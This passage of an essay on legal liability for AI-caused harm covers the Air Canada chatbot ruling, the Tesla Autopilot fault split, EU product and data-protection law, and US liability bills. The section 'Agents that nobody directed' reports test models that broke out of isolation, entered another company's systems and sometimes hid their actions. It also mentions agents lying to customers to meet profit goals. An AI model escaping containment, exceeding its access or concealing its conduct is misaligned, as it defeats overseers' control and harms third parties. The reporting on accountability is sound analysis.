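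Moffatt claimed C$880. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, is not a court, as Business Law Today notes. It rejected one of the airline's arguments, which it summarised in a sentence that Law360 quotes: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". According to Kirsten Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages. The correct rule was elsewhere on the website, but Business Law Today notes that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another.

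The tribunal compared the airline with a careful airline, so it did not have to find an employee who knew that the chatbot was wrong. Negligence law can therefore deal with some cases of many hands, those in which a careful organisation would have combined the knowledge and power that different people held. It would not help against the careful benefits agency, which by definition did what a careful agency would do.

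Even a careless agency can be hard to sue. In the 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that a man refused unemployment benefit could appeal against the refusal and recover the benefit, but could not sue the officer for negligence, because the officer owed him no duty of care. In a system like this, the family depends much more on a good appeals tribunal than on negligence law.

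### Dividing the fault between a driver and a carmaker

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the company settled and prosecutors charged the safety driver. In a later case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, a civil court held both the driver and the manufacturer responsible.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

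In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). That left 67% for McGee. The jurors valued the losses at about $129 million, so the division worked out as follows:

| | Share of fault | Share of the $129 million in losses | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86.4 million | None |
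| Tesla | 33% | About $42.6 million | $200 million |

Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with both, so the verdict did not order him to pay his share. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter a wrongdoer rather than compensate the victim, made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed, even though the jury found the driver twice as responsible as Tesla for the crash.

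Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August. In July, a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked the court to throw out the verdict. The coalition objected to a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). WLF, a legal foundation that often supports businesses in court, argued that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

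The punitive award depends on the jury's view that Tesla behaved badly, so an appeals court could cut it and still accept that Tesla was partly at fault. The percentages also show that a driver's obvious carelessness need not excuse the company that designed the system he was using. But the percentages are a judgment, and another jury could have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence without any formula to prove it wrong.

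Suppose the family in the benefits case lost £10,000 and a court divided the fault in the same way, with 70% assigned to the agency, including its manager's and officer's share, and 30% to the software company. If each party owes only its own share and the software company has gone bankrupt, the family receives £7,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole £10,000 from the agency, which must then try to recover £3,000 from the company. A model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers of AI. It would also void contracts that shift a large developer's liability onto smaller businesses.

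If Kiener is right that each contributor is answerable for the whole harm, the duty to give an account does not have to be divided into shares that add up to 100%, as compensation does. Tesla owes a third of the compensation, but it would still have to explain the whole crash.

### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she need not prove that anyone was careless.

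A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability merely by saying, as Matthias's programmer did, that the machine learned the behaviour for itself. The manufacturer normally has a defence if nothing known to science at the time could have revealed the defect.

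The directive also helps victims who don't know how a system works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a victim may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The family in the benefits case would get little from these rules. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover lost income on its own. If a defect in the model caused the family to lose their home and the loss made the mother ill, they could claim for her illness but not for the missing payments.

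The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, could have helped with such losses. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, if someone had breached a duty of care, presume that the breach led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims with a claim based on fault must still rely on national rules.

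American proposals differ more widely. A model strict-liability bill, also by the Future of Life Institute (2026), would not require victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of such models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety protocols and transparency reports. A developer that was merely careless would be liable under the institute's bill but could escape liability under the Illinois one.

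Strict liability is easier to justify for a company than for the benefits officer. The company can test the product, insure itself and raise its prices to cover the cost of accidents. If the officer had to pay for every wrong score she approved, one family's claim could bankrupt her without making the next score more accurate.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or the law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human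 to intervene.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an agency could add an officer who approves every recommendation. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The officer who presses the key before the page has loaded would surely not meet that standard.

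The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because the bank had made it, and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

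The benefits agency is in a similar position if it buys scores and its officers almost always follow them. However, the court did not say what counts as "strongly". An officer who rejects one score in 50 may be exercising judgement on the hard cases or occasionally entering the wrong decision. A court would need evidence about reviewers to tell which, and agencies seldom collect it.

In February 2025, the court decided what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal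 data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

This is close to what the family in the benefits case needs. If the agency told them their score would have been 20 without the rise in income, they could look for the payslip that explained the rise. Coeckelbergh's point that people do not need a complete causal history fits the judgment well.

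The EU's AI Act sets duties meant to help human reviewers before a decision goes wrong. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Decisions about public benefits count as high-risk. Both sets of duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

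The requirements in these two articles resemble the conditions for blaming the officer fairly. Training gives her knowledge, and authority gives her a choice. The requirements don't include time, unless "support" covers it. A regulator enforcing Article 26 against the agency should probably begin with the six-minute limit.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act for concentrating on the provider, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system, which the provider does not control. A duty to make people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should demand awareness rather than regulate the risk itself, and they want the accompanying technical standards to draw on current research. In the European experiment, warning professionals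 about a discriminatory AI made no measurable difference to how often they followed it, which supports these doubts. An agency could give and document such warnings regularly while its officers still approved every recommendation.

### Agents that nobody directed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of isolation and gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and calls the incident a "warning shot" about AI agents that can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that in some cases the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

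People may still be responsible for actions that "no human directed". People chose to run the tests, and by OpenAI's own account they ran them under reduced safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledges that an internal team had noticed some unauthorised behaviour in late May, but that its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a security problem in early July. Large organisations often fail in this way. A court hearing a negligence claim could ask whether a careful company would have passed the warning on.

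Outsiders can ask such questions only if they learn that something happened. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident within days of discovering it. In September, however, it confirmed another incident, involving a German wiki, only after a press report exposed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared, and that its disclosure practices "need to expand". The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category.

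*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends rules on what incident reports should include and what records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. Liability depends on such records because, without them, the owner of a damaged website may be unable to prove whose agent visited it.

Congress is considering rules that would make developers pay for such harm. The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would also require incident reporting and allow civil penalties, according to a statement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only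 after 18 months. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some obstacles to third-party lawsuits against AI companies (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

If the SAFE AI Act became law in this form, the developer would be liable for its model's break-in, and a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to find an employee who ordered or intended it. This would prevent the agent's independence from defeating a claim for damages, as it otherwise might, without giving the agent any legal status.

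The clause would do less for people harmed by an AI system that works as intended. The fraud score estimated a risk from the data the agency supplied, as it was meant to, and an officer acted on the estimate. Courts could also find it hard to decide what counts as "unintended". If a company tells an agent to win customers by almost any means and the agent lies to them, the company may say it never wanted lies, and its customers may say it got what it asked for. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who set a machine a profit goal rarely stayed honest, which suggests that vague instructions will cause many such disputes.

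### Paying without explaining

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt without having to establish why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. It only had to find that the answer was wrong and that the airline had not taken enough care. Strict liability requires even less proof of how a harm came about. Needing less proof makes claims cheaper and quicker for victims, but it can also mean that nobody investigates the cause.

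A company may even prefer to pay, because a quick settlement can cost less than a trial in which engineers have to testify and internal emails become public. An insurer may cover the bill without knowing anything about the model. The family in the benefits case could receive its £10,000 from a firm that has never heard of the officer, while the agency keeps using the same income data for other families.

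The person who owes the money and the person who can explain the decision may also work for different organisations. In the SCHUFA case, the bank had the power to grant the loan, but the credit agency could explain the score. The court could give the applicant rights against the agency because somebody there knew how it calculated the score. If even the engineers cannot say why a model produced a particular result, a judge can make the company pay but cannot make it explain the result.

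She can still require people to account for what they did. Someone decided to buy the model, saw the test results and accepted the error rate, and a court or tribunal can call that person to explain those choices. This can happen only if the law gives the family a right to an answer as well as a right to money, and the agency records who made each choice.
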